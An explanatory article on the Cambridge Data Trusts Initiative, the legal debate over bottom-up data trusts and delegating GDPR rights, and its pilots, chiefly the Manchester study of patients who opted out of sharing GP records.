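# Sylvie Delacroix, the Data Trusts Initiative and its pilot projects

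## What a data trust is, and how the Data Trusts Initiative came about

A data trust is an arrangement in which independent trustees manage data, or legal rights over data, for the benefit of a defined group of people. The Data Trusts Initiative, a programme at the University of Cambridge, began in October 2020 to find out whether such trusts could work in practice. The legal scholar Sylvie Delacroix and the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence chaired it, and Jessica Montgomery, who had worked in science policy, directed it. With money from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, which supports work on AI and data, the initiative paid for seven research projects and three pilots. One pilot was in the fishing town of Brixham in Devon, another developed around a Scottish study of mothers and children, and the third dealt with the records that family doctors (GPs) in England keep about their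 patients.

The initiative set out to test the bottom-up data trust, a version of the idea that Delacroix and Lawrence proposed in 2019. In this version, people choose to pool their rights over data about themselves, and a trustee exercises those rights for all of them.

### Data rights, and the trouble with using them alone

Data protection law in Britain and the European Union gives people several rights over data about them. Under the right of access, a person can ask an organisation for a copy of the data it holds about them. The right to erasure lets them demand deletion in some circumstances, and the right to portability lets them take certain data away in a form that another service can read. People exercise these rights against a data controller, which is an organisation, such as a retailer or a GP practice, that decides why and how it uses personal data.

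Few people benefit much from these rights. When it launched the initiative, the University of Cambridge said that exercising them can demand "considerable knowledge, time, and energy", especially when organisations use and re-use the same data. In its first working paper, *Data trusts*, the Data Trusts Initiative (2020) judged that many people lacked the time, resources and expertise to exercise them.

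Besides the effort involved, individuals have little bargaining power. A person who dislikes the terms of a digital service can accept them or go without, as the Data Trusts Initiative (2021) wrote in its reply to a European consultation, and a large company loses almost nothing when one customer leaves. People also can't detect some harms by looking only at their own data. *Data Trusts* (Alan Turing Institute and Jesus College Intellectual Forum, 2019), the note of a workshop that Delacroix and Lawrence helped to organise, pointed out that harmless-looking data can become revealing when linked with other data, and that holding data about a great many people brings power. On this view, groups need some power of their own, which people cannot get by exercising their rights one by one.

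If 20,000 customers of a supermarket chain pooled their rights, their trustee could request all their loyalty-card records and pass them to a research project that the members support. The trustee could also warn the chain that 20,000 erasure requests will follow unless it stops selling the records to others, a threat that no single customer could make effectively. On the King's College London page *Professor Sylvie Delacroix*, Delacroix briefly describes more modest uses: a trustee may be able to get better terms from service providers, or to monitor agreements under which organisations share data. Whether the law lets people hand over their rights in this way is in dispute.

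### How a trust works

A trust is an old device of English law in which one person, the trustee, holds something and must manage it for the benefit of somebody else, the beneficiary, or for a purpose the courts will enforce. If a parent leaves a house in trust for young children, the trustee becomes its legal owner but may not sell it and keep the money.

According to the Alan Turing Institute and Jesus College Intellectual Forum, a valid trust must have a trustee, a subject matter, and either identifiable beneficiaries or an exclusively charitable purpose. They added that the subject matter "need not be defined as 'property'". Much of the later legal argument depends on this point, because lawyers doubt that anyone can own data as they own a house.

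Unlike an ordinary service provider, a trustee has a fiduciary duty, the legal duty of undivided loyalty to the beneficiaries. A company that stores people's data under a contract owes them what the contract promises and may otherwise pursue its own profit. A trustee must put the beneficiaries first in every decision and act impartially, prudently and transparently. Courts supervise trustees, and beneficiaries can ask a judge to step in. Delacroix and Lawrence wanted data trustees who had the time and skill to act and were legally forbidden to act for anyone but the beneficiaries.

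### Two meanings of "data trust"

In Britain around 2019 the phrase "data trust" had two meanings. In October 2018 the Open Data Institute (ODI), a non-profit organisation that works with companies and governments on access to data, adopted "a legal structure that provides independent stewardship of data" as its working definition. It then ran three pilots with the British government's Office for AI until the end of March 2019, according to the ODI's *Join a group to openly explore data trusts*. Each involved a group of organisations that wanted to place data they had collected under independent control. The institute's lawyers advised against using trust law for this, largely because they thought data could not be the property of a trust. Jack Hardinges, who led the institute's programme on data institutions, later added "fiduciary" to the definition, but held that legal forms other than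 trusts could also impose a fiduciary duty.

Delacroix and Lawrence's version of a data trust starts with the people the data is about, who choose to join and contribute their rights rather than datasets. It aims to shift power away from the organisations that hold the data. The ODI pilots could show whether companies and public bodies would give up some control over data they held, but not whether citizens would pool their rights or whether a data controller would negotiate with the citizens' trustee.

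The two camps argued over who could use the name. The Alan Turing Institute and Jesus College Intellectual Forum warned of "trust-washing", meaning the use of the term for systems that give the public no real part and do not help people assert their rights together. They accepted that agreements between organisations may be the better tool where the data raises no personal or intellectual property rights, as in a project that combined several organisations' datasets to fight the illegal wildlife trade. Hardinges replied that their definition tied the legal features of a trust to just one of the purposes it could serve. The ODI's side already had a working example in UK Biobank, a charitable company that has looked after genetic data and samples from about half a million people since 2006, and whose directors act as charity trustees. Trustee-like duties over data were therefore not new, and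 did not depend on a trust in the strict sense. The untested part of the bottom-up version was having people pool their rights themselves.

### From a workshop to a funded programme

Lawrence had been writing about data trusts for some years. The Wikipedia entry *Neil Lawrence* lists his *Guardian* article "Data trusts could allay our privacy fears", dated 3 June 2016. In 2019, Delacroix and Lawrence published the full proposal, "Bottom-up data Trusts: disturbing the 'one size fits all' approach to data governance", in *International Data Privacy Law*.

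On 23 September 2019 the two of them and Julian Huppert held the workshop at Jesus College, Cambridge, with support from Montgomery. The Alan Turing Institute and Jesus College Intellectual Forum sponsored it and said that their note of the day did not record an agreed position. The note includes several fundamental questions about data trusts. One concern was that only people who understand trusts might join, so that data trusts would protect those who needed it least. Enrolling people by default would bring in more of them but partly undermine the idea of choice. Participants also asked what would happen if a person joined two trusts, how a member could withdraw permission, and whether a trust should gather its members' data in one place, since a large central store is a tempting target for attackers.

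The University of Cambridge announced the Data Trusts Initiative on 21 October 2020. Its Department of Computer Science and Technology hosted the programme, in collaboration with the University of Birmingham, where Delacroix then worked. The stated aim was to take data trusts "from theory to practice", first through research and then through pilots that would help communities set up their own institutions.

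The Data Trusts Initiative announced research grants of up to £15,000 a project on 17 December 2020. It took applications until 29 January 2021 and wanted at least interim findings by that September. It chose seven projects, which it presented in *A Research Agenda for Data Trusts* (2021). One, by Aline Blankertz of the German think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, looked at existing use cases. The other projects' questions included how data trusts could work in cities, or in countries without a tradition of trust law, and whether the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, allows people to mandate their rights to a trust (Data Trusts Initiative, 2021). That last question was still open when the initiative began to look for pilots a month later.

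### What the initiative asked of a pilot

The call for pilots went out on 28 July 2021. Anyone could apply, from any country or sector, by sending an expression of interest before the end of September; the team then invited a shortlist to make full applications. The Data Trusts Initiative asked for three things, and the Data Trusts Initiative spelled them out further in its answers to applicants' questions:

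- independent stewardship, in which a trustee looks after data rights on behalf of the beneficiaries;
- collective negotiation of the terms of data use, so that individuals and groups can influence what happens to data about them;
- strong safeguards against misuse, resting on the trustee's fiduciary duties and on the power of the courts to intervene.

These are a fair standard for judging the pilots, since the initiative set them itself, though they are hard to meet. A survey of what people would want from a trust can help prepare for independent stewardship, but stewardship itself requires trustees who are in office and have decisions to make, and negotiation requires a data controller to negotiate with.

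The application form was less strict than the call about the use of trust law. In its *Pilot Funding Expression of Interest Questions* (2021), the initiative asked how far applicants were considering trust law as their legal basis. The possible answers ranged from planning to use it to having considered it and preferred something else, and the initiative told applicants that there was no right or wrong answer. Applicants therefore did not need a legal trust to apply, although the safeguards in the call were those of trust law. An applicant without one could try to provide similar safeguards as UK Biobank had, through a charity whose trustees owe duties under charity law. But those duties are owed to the charity's purposes, which binds trustees less tightly than duties owed to named people who have handed over their rights.

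Cambridge announced the first pilots on 15 March 2022, and successful applicants had to spend their money by 31 December 2022 or return it. That left the first pilots only about nine and a half months to gain a community's support, agree on a legal form, find trustees and obtain some data.

### The pilots and the money

Gardner (2022), announcing the pilots for Cambridge, named the Brixham Data Trust, led by the architects Natasha Nicholson and Pamela Charlick, and the Born in Scotland Data Trust, led by Jessica Bell of the University of Warwick. Neither project was yet running a trust, so it was premature for the announcement to describe a move "from theory to real-world deployment in three fast-paced years". In the same text, Gardner wrote of "first steps".

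The third pilot, the General Practice Data Trust, does not appear there. Devaney (2023), the University of Manchester health lawyer who led it, was presenting it alongside the other two by January 2023. Her team studied patients who had opted out of sharing their GP records. The University of Manchester's *General Practice Data Trust (GPDT) Pilot Study* names the initiative as the pilot's funder.

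Cambridge did not give the size of the McGovern donation in its launch announcement or on its page for donors, *New Data Trusts Initiative will spearhead community-focused data governance*. The only figure for the pilot grants is a ceiling. The Data Trusts Initiative was open to bids of "up to £100-150,000" and wanted to discuss exact figures with each applicant. If all three pilots had received £150,000 and all seven research projects £15,000, the grants would have come to £555,000. The actual total may well be lower, and this estimate excludes staff and events.

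The initiative is probably no longer active in practice, and the University of Cambridge seems to have let it lapse without formally closing it. In August 2026 the university's list of news about the initiative had four items, the latest being the pilot announcement of March 2022. Its main page on the initiative was still online that month, with the original promise that the programme "will fund research". However, in July 2026 the Bennett School of Public Policy's profile *Jessica Montgomery* still listed the initiative among the programmes she leads.

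### Who did what

Delacroix was involved in nearly every stage. She wrote the founding paper with Lawrence, organised the workshop with him and Huppert, and chaired the initiative with Lawrence. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body on data and AI, also credits her as co-creator of the data trusts website. For the initiative's blog, she interviewed people who could influence the idea's prospects in law and policy. In January 2021 she spoke with Ben McFarlane, a trust lawyer at Oxford, and Paul Nemitz of the European Commission about whether people could delegate their data rights under a proposed EU law, the Data Governance Act. In March she talked to Astha Kapoor, co-founder of the Aapti Institute, about proposals in India for governing non-personal data, and in September to Mark Surman, then executive director of Mozilla, which was funding its own data stewardship projects.

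Lawrence, the DeepMind Professor of Machine Learning at Cambridge, contributed technical expertise and an institutional base, as the initiative was part of a wider research agenda that he led in the department. His case for the initiative began with the benefits of AI, which he said at the launch require a data infrastructure that people can trust with their vulnerabilities.

Jessica Montgomery was Director of the Data Trusts Initiative, according to her University of Cambridge staff page. At the same time, she was executive director of a Cambridge programme on AI in scientific research. She co-wrote work on data governance with both chairs and, according to her OECD profile, co-led a data trusts project for the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body. She now directs ai@cam, Cambridge's university-wide programme on AI.

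Delacroix moved to King's College London on 1 March 2024, according to *Professor Sylvie Delacroix appointed as inaugural Jeff Price Chair in Digital Law*. She still holds that chair and directs the university's Centre for Data Futures. King's credits her work with leading to "the first data trusts pilots worldwide" in 2022, which is true only of bottom-up trusts, since the ODI had finished its three pilots in 2019. The McGovern Foundation has continued to back her, and in December 2024 King's announced in *Centre for Data Futures secures prestigious Patrick J. McGovern Foundation grant funding* that the foundation would pay for a Data Empowerment Clinic, where students and community groups learn how to set up arrangements of this sort.

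## The legal argument and the initiative's public reports

The case for bottom-up data trusts begins with a harm that builds up slowly. Shopping, sleep and friendships leave data behind, and hardly any single fact in it matters. But Delacroix and Lawrence argue in *Bottom-up data Trusts* that over the years these facts add up to a detailed picture of a person that others continually use to judge them. People can contest a bank's refusal to give them a mortgage, but few will contest the many small decisions about what to show or offer them, which together can alter a life.

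They call this harm "social cruelty", a term borrowed from the philosopher Andrea Sangiovanni, who uses it for the wrongful use of someone's vulnerability to damage their sense of self. In their view, people lose some of their freedom to decide who to be when strangers can access machine-readable records of their past.

### Remedies that fall short

One popular proposal is to make people the owners of their data. Delacroix and Lawrence compare this with owning a stretch of river bank, where people upstream and downstream have claims on the same water. Ownership would also leave each person to monitor her data by herself.

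Consent has a similar weakness, because it assumes that people understand the terms on offer and could bargain over them. The GDPR partly makes up for this by limiting what companies may do, whatever a customer has agreed to. Delacroix and Lawrence consider such limits necessary. But the limits are the same for everybody, while people differ in how much risk they accept and what they want their data to achieve.

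The American legal scholar Jack Balkin proposed another remedy, the "information fiduciary". Companies that collect data would accept a duty of loyalty to their users in return for tax breaks or other incentives. Delacroix and Lawrence object that such a company would have divided loyalties, like a doctor who owns shares in the company that makes the drugs she prescribes. Its managers must make money for shareholders, partly from the data they are supposed to use in the users' interest. The duty would also not cover data brokers, firms that trade in data about people with whom they have no contract.

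Balkin had foreseen the conflict and wanted a duty narrow enough to let companies keep making money. Such a duty is less useful to users, but it would bind the company that already has the data, whereas an independent trustee must first get that company to cooperate.

### Why a trust, and why several

Delacroix and Lawrence want the duty to fall on somebody with no business interest in the data. Negligence law would require only reasonable care, which is less than a trustee's undivided loyalty. Trust law also shifts the burden of proof, so if a member sues, the trustees must show that they did their duty. But a trustee with neither money nor insurance cannot compensate anyone for a data leak, however strict the duty. Delacroix and Lawrence leave open who should pay for insurance, and whether the state should fund data trustees as it funds doctors.

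They want many trusts because no single one could suit everybody. One might give medical researchers free access, another might seek the highest price, and a third might share as little as possible. People would choose among them and switch when their views changed. For this to work, new trusts must be easy to set up and members' data must be secure. Trustees must also be able to move data between computer systems and demand its erasure from any of them.

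A trust's bargaining power comes from its size, and Delacroix and Lawrence expect the most popular trusts to have the most influence over companies. Many small trusts would therefore give people more choice but less bargaining power than a few large ones would.

### Holding a right in trust

The ODI's lawyers doubted that data could be the property of a trust. Delacroix and Lawrence answer that trustees hold rights, not the things themselves. A trustee in charge of a bank account holds a right to payment from the bank, and such trusts are common. Even a trustee of land, on this analysis, holds a right to the land. If so, it hardly matters whether data is property, only whether a trustee can hold the rights over data that the GDPR gives people.

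Trust law allows people to put many kinds of rights in trust, but not the right to vote. In 1992 a Canadian appeal court also excluded a licence to practise dentistry, because it was too closely tied to the dentist. Delacroix and Lawrence see no such obstacle for data rights. Yet they trace data protection to human rights, which fits badly with this view, because the more a right exists to protect someone's dignity, the more it resembles the right to vote rather than a bank balance.

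### A worked case: loyalty cards

Delacroix and Lawrence give only two short paragraphs to loyalty-card data, but the example shows well how a trust would operate. Researchers who study diet usually ask people what they eat, and the answers lean towards what people think they should eat. Supermarket loyalty schemes hold a more reliable record. Researchers have made little use of it because the terms customers accept when they sign up do not normally provide for medical research. A trust could commit in advance to releasing its members' records for such research on certain conditions.

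Members would pool three rights under the GDPR.

| Right | What the trustees could ask of the retailer | Where the law stops |
|---|---|---|
| Access | A copy of all the data it holds about each member | The retailer has a month to reply and may send the data in any format |
| Portability | Purchase records in a machine-readable form, ready for a research team | Covers only data that members provided, knowingly or not, and only if the retailer relies on consent or a contract |
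| Erasure | Deletion of the records if the trustees disapprove of how the retailer uses them | Applies only in some circumstances, and the retailer may be able to plead an overriding legitimate interest |

Portability would help the researchers most, but it is narrow. It would cover the list of purchases and exclude anything the retailer has inferred from them, such as a prediction that a household is about to change supermarket. If the retailer relies on its own "legitimate interests", a legal ground that requires no consent, portability does not apply. The trustees would then have to use the right of access and accept whatever format the retailer sends.

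The threat of erasure is weaker than it first appears. A retailer that received 20,000 requests at once would have a lot of work, but it could lawfully refuse some of them, perhaps many. A member who changed her mind also could not always withdraw her records from the researchers, because the GDPR lets them keep data if losing it would seriously impair the study.

Retailers may also answer access requests badly. Delacroix and Lawrence cite a 2018 study by Mahieu and colleagues of replies to such requests. A substantial share of the organisations did not comply with the law, and some large ones said they had never received such a request before.

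Trustees would have even fewer rights to use against credit reference agencies, which collect people's financial records for lenders. The agencies rely on legitimate interests as their legal basis, so the right to portability does not apply and they can usually refuse erasure. Trustees could mainly use the right to information to press for openness. Genetic data raises a different problem because relatives share it. Delacroix and Lawrence suggest a family trust, to which one person contributes genetic data for the benefit of children or other relatives. For medical records, the benefit is that people who join a trust while healthy can think about sharing before a frightening diagnosis.

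### Support from trust lawyers, and its limits

Three legal scholars in Singapore also rejected the ODI's legal advice. In *The Basics of Private and Public Data Trusts*, Lau, Penner and Wong (2020) answered two further objections from the ODI's lawyers. The first was that trustees must serve the beneficiaries and so could not use data for the wider public. Lau and colleagues replied that charitable trusts do serve the wider public, and that useful research counts as a charitable purpose. The second was that companies would stay away because trustees may not profit from a trust. Lau and colleagues called this "clearly wrongly conceived", since a trustee can also be one of the beneficiaries.

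This is limited support for the bottom-up version, because all the trusts that Lau and colleagues work through start with an organisation that has a dataset. In one, a phone company and a transport company give a trustee access to their data under contract, so that the companies can develop apps together and share the profits. In another, the British Trust for Ornithology opens bird-watchers' records to researchers. Organisations like these can write contracts that make the access rights transferable, but a shopper cannot do the same with rights that come from legislation.

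Trust law allows some rights that cannot be transferred to be held in trust, but in a way that is awkward for data trusts. In *Don King Productions v Warren*, the English Court of Appeal accepted that someone with a contractual right to another person's services could hold that right in trust, even though he could not assign it. Delacroix and Lawrence rely on the case. But in a trust of this kind the original holder of the right becomes the trustee and, as Lau and colleagues point out, nobody else can take over the right. With loyalty cards, each shopper would be the trustee of her own right of access, and the independent trustee would hold none of these rights.

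It may be possible to split the job, so that the shopper keeps the legal right and a separate managing trustee decides how to use it. Lau and colleagues mention such a split as the way to replace a trustee who has died or become unfit, but they do not apply it to data rights.

Data protection law would also limit what trustees can do. In the 2019 working-paper version of their article, Lau and colleagues explained that a trustee who has some control over how and why personal data is used is probably a data controller, and has a controller's duties. These duties override the terms of the trust. If a member withdraws consent, for example, the trustee must generally stop using that member's data, even if the trust deed requires the trustee to supply it for research. A trustee who merely follows instructions would avoid most of these duties, but Delacroix and Lawrence want trustees who use their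 own judgement.

### Whether people can delegate data rights

A trustee who cannot own members' rights might still exercise them as a representative. Article 80 of the GDPR lets people mandate a non-profit body to complain to a regulator or go to court for them, but it does not mention the rights of access, erasure or portability. Delacroix and Lawrence concluded in 2019 that these rights were "not mandatable to a third party" and that lawmakers would have to act. They thought a national law allowing such mandates would probably be compatible with EU law, since companies would have no greater obligations than before. They also pointed out that the ODI's alternatives, contracts and companies, would face the same difficulty when used to exercise people's rights for them.

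The European Commission's draft Data Governance Act of November 2020 added to the problem. According to its Recital 24, an explanatory passage, only individuals could exercise their GDPR rights, and they could not delegate them to a data cooperative. The same presumably applied to trusts. The Data Trusts Initiative's *Response to the consultation on the Data Governance Act*, of January 2021, argued that a data trust need not involve a transfer of rights, because its founders can design it so that members can withdraw their rights.

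This addresses the transfer of members' rights, but the draft also ruled out delegating them. A trustee who cannot own members' rights or exercise them on their behalf can do little more than advise.

The Act the EU adopted in 2022 dropped this wording. Its recitals describe GDPR rights as personal and say they cannot be waived, which leaves room for a representative to exercise them. By then Delacroix had changed her view. In an article that year with three co-authors, she argued that existing private law already lets people mandate others to exercise their data rights, though she wanted stronger safeguards for people who do so.

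This makes a data trust easier to start but may weaken its bargaining position. Because members can withdraw their mandate at any time, they are well protected against a bad trustee, but the trustee cannot promise a retailer that they will all keep to a deal.

### The law in 2026

The EU's Data Governance Act works on the basis that third parties may exercise these rights, according to the UK government's *Empowering people through data intermediaries* (2026). Organisations that offer such services must notify a regulator and may display an official logo once the regulator confirms that they follow the rules.

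In November 2025 the Commission proposed making registration voluntary as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. The package is not yet law. The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), and White reported the next day in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that three-way negotiations among the EU institutions would follow.

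British law neither forbids nor expressly allows people to delegate their data rights of access, erasure and portability, as the UK government acknowledged when it asked for evidence in 2025. The government received 59 full responses, and most respondents who addressed the point found the law unclear, according to its *Data intermediaries* (2025). Data controllers cite this uncertainty when they reject requests that intermediaries send on people's behalf.

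A formal consultation followed from June to August 2026. Its most direct option is to write permission to delegate into the UK GDPR. Others include an authorisation scheme for intermediaries and new guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator. The UK government conceded that the regulator's earlier guidance had not changed companies' behaviour as hoped. It does not appear to have chosen among the options yet.

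Some organisations have gone ahead regardless. Worker Info Exchange, which the government classes as a data trust, has sent thousands of access requests for gig-economy workers who want to know what data companies hold about them and to challenge unfair automated decisions. People in Britain can therefore already use the right of access collectively, at least where companies cooperate. California goes further by letting consumers appoint an agent to make requests. Companies there may ask for proof of the agent's authority and check directly with the consumer, which suggests that the risk of fraud can be managed without banning delegation.

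### The working papers and the 2021 survey

The initiative published three working papers while much of this was unsettled. The first, in 2020, presented data trusts as a way to share data while preventing harm, and considered how to design them to complement data cooperatives and other intermediaries. The second made an international comparison, which mattered because many countries have no tradition of trust law, and German and Italian property law do not ordinarily cover intangible data. The initiative argued that other legal systems have equivalents to the principles of trust law. The third was the research agenda with its seven funded projects. All three came out before the first pilots began, so they are useful on law and design but contain no results from the initiative's own trusts.

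Delacroix also contributed to a report on legal mechanisms for data stewardship, which the Ada Lovelace Institute and the British government's advisory AI Council published in March 2021. The report gave data trusts less prominence than the 2019 paper did, treating them as one of three approaches, alongside data cooperatives and arrangements based on contracts or companies.

In 2021, the Aapti Institute and the ODI carried out a survey and review of existing projects for the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), as part of a project that Lawrence co-led. The survey had 45 respondents. Projects typically performed four or five of the six functions that the researchers considered central to a data trust, and the clear gap was the role of trustees. GPAI's *Enabling data sharing for social benefit through data trusts* describes a growing community with very diverse working practices and legal frameworks,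 and says the idea is still some way from working as intended.

Funding was another weakness. According to GPAI's *Enabling data sharing for social benefit data trusts interim report*, many early projects depended on philanthropy, public funding or private investment, while others were trying membership fees or charges for access to data.

A survey like this can show what kinds of projects exist and which parts of the model people struggle to build, but not how common data trusts are, because nobody has a full list of projects to sample from and people may describe their own projects generously. The score of four or five out of six also somewhat overstates how closely the projects match the model, since it gives every function the same weight. A project may negotiate well and keep data secure but have no independent trustee, the feature that distinguishes a data trust from an ordinary data-sharing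 scheme.

In a 2024 essay for the journal *Critical AI*, Delacroix returned to the image of the river to discuss generative AI, which is trained on what large numbers of people have written and said. She asked how to rebalance the relationship between these people and the companies that build the models. This is harder for a trust than the loyalty-card case because a trustee must be able to tell whose data it is before exercising anyone's rights over it. A supermarket can look up a member's purchases by card number, but a sentence copied from a public website may have no name attached.

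## The General Practice Data Trust: what patients and doctors said

On 12 May 2021 NHS Digital, which then ran the national data systems of the National Health Service (NHS) in England, told GPs that it would collect their patients' records centrally under a plan called General Practice Data for Planning and Research (GPDPR). According to use MY data's *GP Data for Planning and Research (GPDPR)*, NHS Digital planned to start in July and include every practice in England. The collection would replace about 300 separate ones and use codes in place of patients' identities. Researchers and health planners could then use the records of everyone who had not opted out.

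GPs are the first doctors most patients see, so their records cover almost every prescription, blood test and referral. The Oxford professor Ben Goldacre called GP data "the jewel in the crown of NHS data" (quoted in Redhead, Bowden and colleagues, 2024, *Unlocking the promise of UK health data*).

Campaigners thought the plan was too secretive and urged people to opt out. Tazare, Henderson and colleagues (2024), in *NHS national data opt-outs*, counted 1,339,862 new opt-outs between 31 May and 30 June 2021. The share of patients in England who had opted out rose from 2.77% to 4.97% in that month, and among people in their forties it more than doubled. The overall share hardly changed between late 2021 and January 2024, when it was 5.40%. The opt-out applies to most research and planning that uses confidential NHS records, so people who used it to object to GPDPR also withdrew from many other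 studies.

NHS Digital postponed the programme and promised to redesign it. The patients' action resembled the mass erasure request with which a data trust might threaten a supermarket, but although the patients could refuse, they had no representative to tell NHS Digital what terms they would accept. Doctors also helped stop the plan by objecting to it, and some GPs had advised all their patients to opt out.

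The opt-outs also weaken research. Tazare and colleagues imagined a study of 10 million adults that has an 80% chance of detecting a certain rise in a rare cancer. If 5% of people opt out at random, the chance falls only to 78%. Bias is a more serious problem. If people with anxiety and people with the cancer are both unusually likely to opt out, researchers may find a link between the two conditions where none exists. They can't easily check, because they have no records for the people who opted out.

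### Whom the team asked

Sarah Devaney's team at Manchester wanted to know why people had opted out and whether a data trust would change their minds. Redhead and colleagues, including Devaney, state that they did not aim to establish a working trust. The pilot could therefore only prepare for the independent stewardship and collective negotiation that the initiative had asked for in its call.

The team had little time. The university's ethics committee approved the surveys and interviews on 16 September 2022 and the focus groups on 10 November, and by late January 2023 Devaney was describing all three as complete. There was no list of people who had opted out, so the researchers had to advertise for them.

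| Method | People | How the team found them |
|---|---|---|
| Patient survey | 184 | Social media, local press, professional contacts and existing relationships |
| GP survey | 86 | An online panel run by the survey company Qualtrics |
| Interviews | 18: ten patients, two GPs or practice managers, and six researchers, campaigners and others | Patients and GPs could volunteer after the survey or without taking it |
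| Two online focus groups | 22 | The Patients Association's weekly email newsletter |

Fifty-three people volunteered for the focus groups. The organisers telephoned 40 of them and chose 24 to get a mix of age, gender, ethnicity and region, and 22 took part. About half had opted out or thought they would have. Several did not know whether they had opted out, and some had tried to and failed without realising it.

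People who read a patients' charity newsletter every week probably know more about the NHS than most patients. At least ten of the focus group members had professional or voluntary roles in health and care or related fields, and Redhead and colleagues accept that some views may have been stronger or more common in these groups than among patients generally. For the interviews, the team kept recruiting until two in a row produced no new themes. This is a reasonable way to collect the range of people's concerns, but it can't show how common each one is.

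The surveys might have helped with that, but Redhead and colleagues left the results out of their article, so it has no percentages for patients or GPs. A number of GPs offered to be interviewed but were too busy to speak to the team in the time available, so doctors are nearly absent from the findings. This is a serious gap, because GP practices are the data controllers for their patients' records and a data trust could do little without their cooperation.

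### Mistrust, profit and the conditions for sharing

Mistrust was the main theme of the focus groups. One member compared the launch of GPDPR to "a thief coming into the house". Others remembered care.data, an earlier plan for a national database that NHS England had abandoned after similar protests. Some feared that the NHS was being privatised by stealth, or that an American company would get their records whether or not they agreed. According to Clinical Services Journal's *Patients happy to share data but want greater control*, members also doubted that the NHS itself would keep their data secure and record it accurately.

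According to Rural Services Network's *Research shows patients want more control* (2023), a few members opted out because they had too little information about the programme to decide, but would have been happy to share their records if they had known more.

Nearly everyone supported medical research, especially research that would help the NHS. People in the focus groups spoke only negatively about private companies' profits, while views in the interviews were a little more mixed. One interviewee expected drug companies to be "making loads" from the data and wanted the NHS to have its share.

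Bowden, Devaney and Cunningham (2024), in *Health data education is the key to unlocking the benefits*, go further, reporting that everyone they interviewed wanted to contribute data to research but felt unable to under the present system. People who want nothing to do with health research are unlikely to volunteer for an hour's interview about it, which makes this agreement less surprising.

Redhead and colleagues drew up a set of "red lines" from what people told them:

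- patients should have some control over who uses their data, how and for what purpose;
- the people in charge should have clear duties to patients;
- the benefits should not go only to large drug companies;
- there should be independent oversight, and some form of redress if things go wrong.

Focus group members wanted to keep this control after agreeing to share their data. They might, for example, approve certain types of organisation or decide case by case. Some wanted to hear about every use of their data.

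They generally liked the idea of a legal trust. According to the Patient Information Forum, they wanted the trustees to include patients and people who understood medicine and data security. But they worried that a trust might become another "little silo", or that "a compliant board of trustees" would run it. The team had asked whether a trust would persuade people to share after all, and general approval is only weak evidence that it would. Redhead and colleagues do not report how many opted-out patients said they would join one.

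### The case for a charity

Because so many participants wanted to give something back to the NHS, Redhead and colleagues looked for a charitable legal form. They ruled out an ordinary company, whose directors owe their duties to the company itself. They also ruled out a traditional charitable trust, which is not a legal person and so cannot sign contracts with researchers in its own name.

They chose the charitable incorporated organisation (CIO), a form that has existed only since 2013. A CIO can make contracts and hold property, and its members have little or no liability for its debts. It deals with one regulator, the Charity Commission, whereas a charitable company must also satisfy Companies House. A charity must have a purpose from a statutory list of 13, which includes "the advancement of health", and must pursue it for the public benefit. Redhead and colleagues expect that the commission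 would register a body that promotes research with GP records "on terms acceptable to patients".

A CIO can use either of two model constitutions. Under the foundation model, the trustees are the only members. The team preferred the association model, in which a wider membership can elect trustees, remove them after a fair process, amend the constitution and close the charity. Patients, GPs and organisations could all join. People could choose to contribute data, become members, or both.

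Drug companies could in principle join too. The charity could exclude them, but Redhead and colleagues suggest it might do better to put them in a separate, fee-paying class of members. Patients who did not want legal duties could be associate members without a vote, as could charities for particular diseases. In return for associate membership, an organisation might have to license its inventions to the NHS at an affordable price.

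The trustees would run the charity, normally without pay, and could delegate some decisions to committees made up of patients and at least one trustee. Ordinary trustees have less freedom, because the Trustee Act 2000 lets them delegate only the carrying out of decisions they have already made. A committee could decide which researchers get access and what they pay. Companies might pay more than universities, and the charity could use the income to maintain the data and keep it secure. It could also require researchers to publish their results openly.

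Elections, fixed terms and the power to remove trustees are a fair response to the fear of a compliant board. The constitution does less to address the fear of another data silo, because avoiding one depends on whether the charity's systems would connect with those of GP practices and the NHS.

Redhead and colleagues see one practical problem with their proposal, which is that the Charity Commission probably lacks the resources to supervise a body that manages GP records for the whole country. They suggest making the trust an exempt charity, which must obey charity law but has a different regulator, as most English universities have the Office for Students. NHS England, which has absorbed NHS Digital, could be the regulator, but that would do little to reassure patients who opted out because they distrusted the NHS's handling of their data.

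### Whom the trustees would serve

Devaney has described the pilot as a test of "bottom-up" stewardship, but the proposed charity differs from Delacroix and Lawrence's model. The team adopted the Open Data Institute's definition of a data trust, and the charity would look after records that patients agree to share, not their pooled legal rights.

A bottom-up trustee serves the trust's members, but the GP charity's trustees would serve the public at large, including people who had never contributed a record.

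Suppose a drug company offers a large fee to use the records in a study that could help many patients, but most of the people who contributed the records object. The trustee of a bottom-up trust would have to put those people first. The charity's trustees would have to ask what best advances health for the public, and might well accept the offer. Contributors who were voting members could try to replace the trustees, but charity law requires members, like trustees, to act in the way they honestly think will best further the charity's purposes, not simply in their own interests. They could cite the words "on terms acceptable to patients" against the deal, and could withdraw their data if the charity's systems allowed it.

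The people in the study might accept this, since most wanted to help other patients and few hoped to gain anything themselves. It fits less well with their wish for control. A charity of this kind suits patients who trust the trustees to judge the public good, and many who opted out in 2021 did so because they did not trust others to do that.

Related research suggests people care more about accountability than the legal form. Bartlett, Ainsworth and colleagues (2024), in *Health Data Stewardship*, used focus groups to find out what an accountable scheme would need, and then compared data trusts with data cooperatives. They concluded that either would have to respond to what citizens require of the people who look after their data. Devaney and three others from the pilot also worked on this paper, so its support is not fully independent.

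### The consent portal

At present, a patient in England can let researchers use either all of her health data or none of it. The people who had opted out disliked this, and in a second phase the Manchester team built a prototype of a more flexible system, an online portal where patients could choose the types of research they would support. They would later learn which projects had used their data and what those projects had achieved. A sample screen lists requests for a fictional patient's data and shows which ones the portal approved or rejected.

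The team tested the portal in focus groups with members of use MY data, a movement of patients and carers interested in how health data is used. Bowden and colleagues found that the testers liked having more control and hearing about results. The testers thought the biggest obstacle was health data literacy, because most people knew too little about health research to make choices that would have the effects they intended. For example, someone might refuse to share her records for fear that insurers would see them, without knowing what security was in place. NHS Digital's published rules already forbid access for insurance or marketing.

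Bowden and colleagues therefore call for a very large public education campaign, starting in schools. This would probably correct some mistaken fears, but it might not win over people who object to private profit from NHS records, since they may already understand the arrangement.

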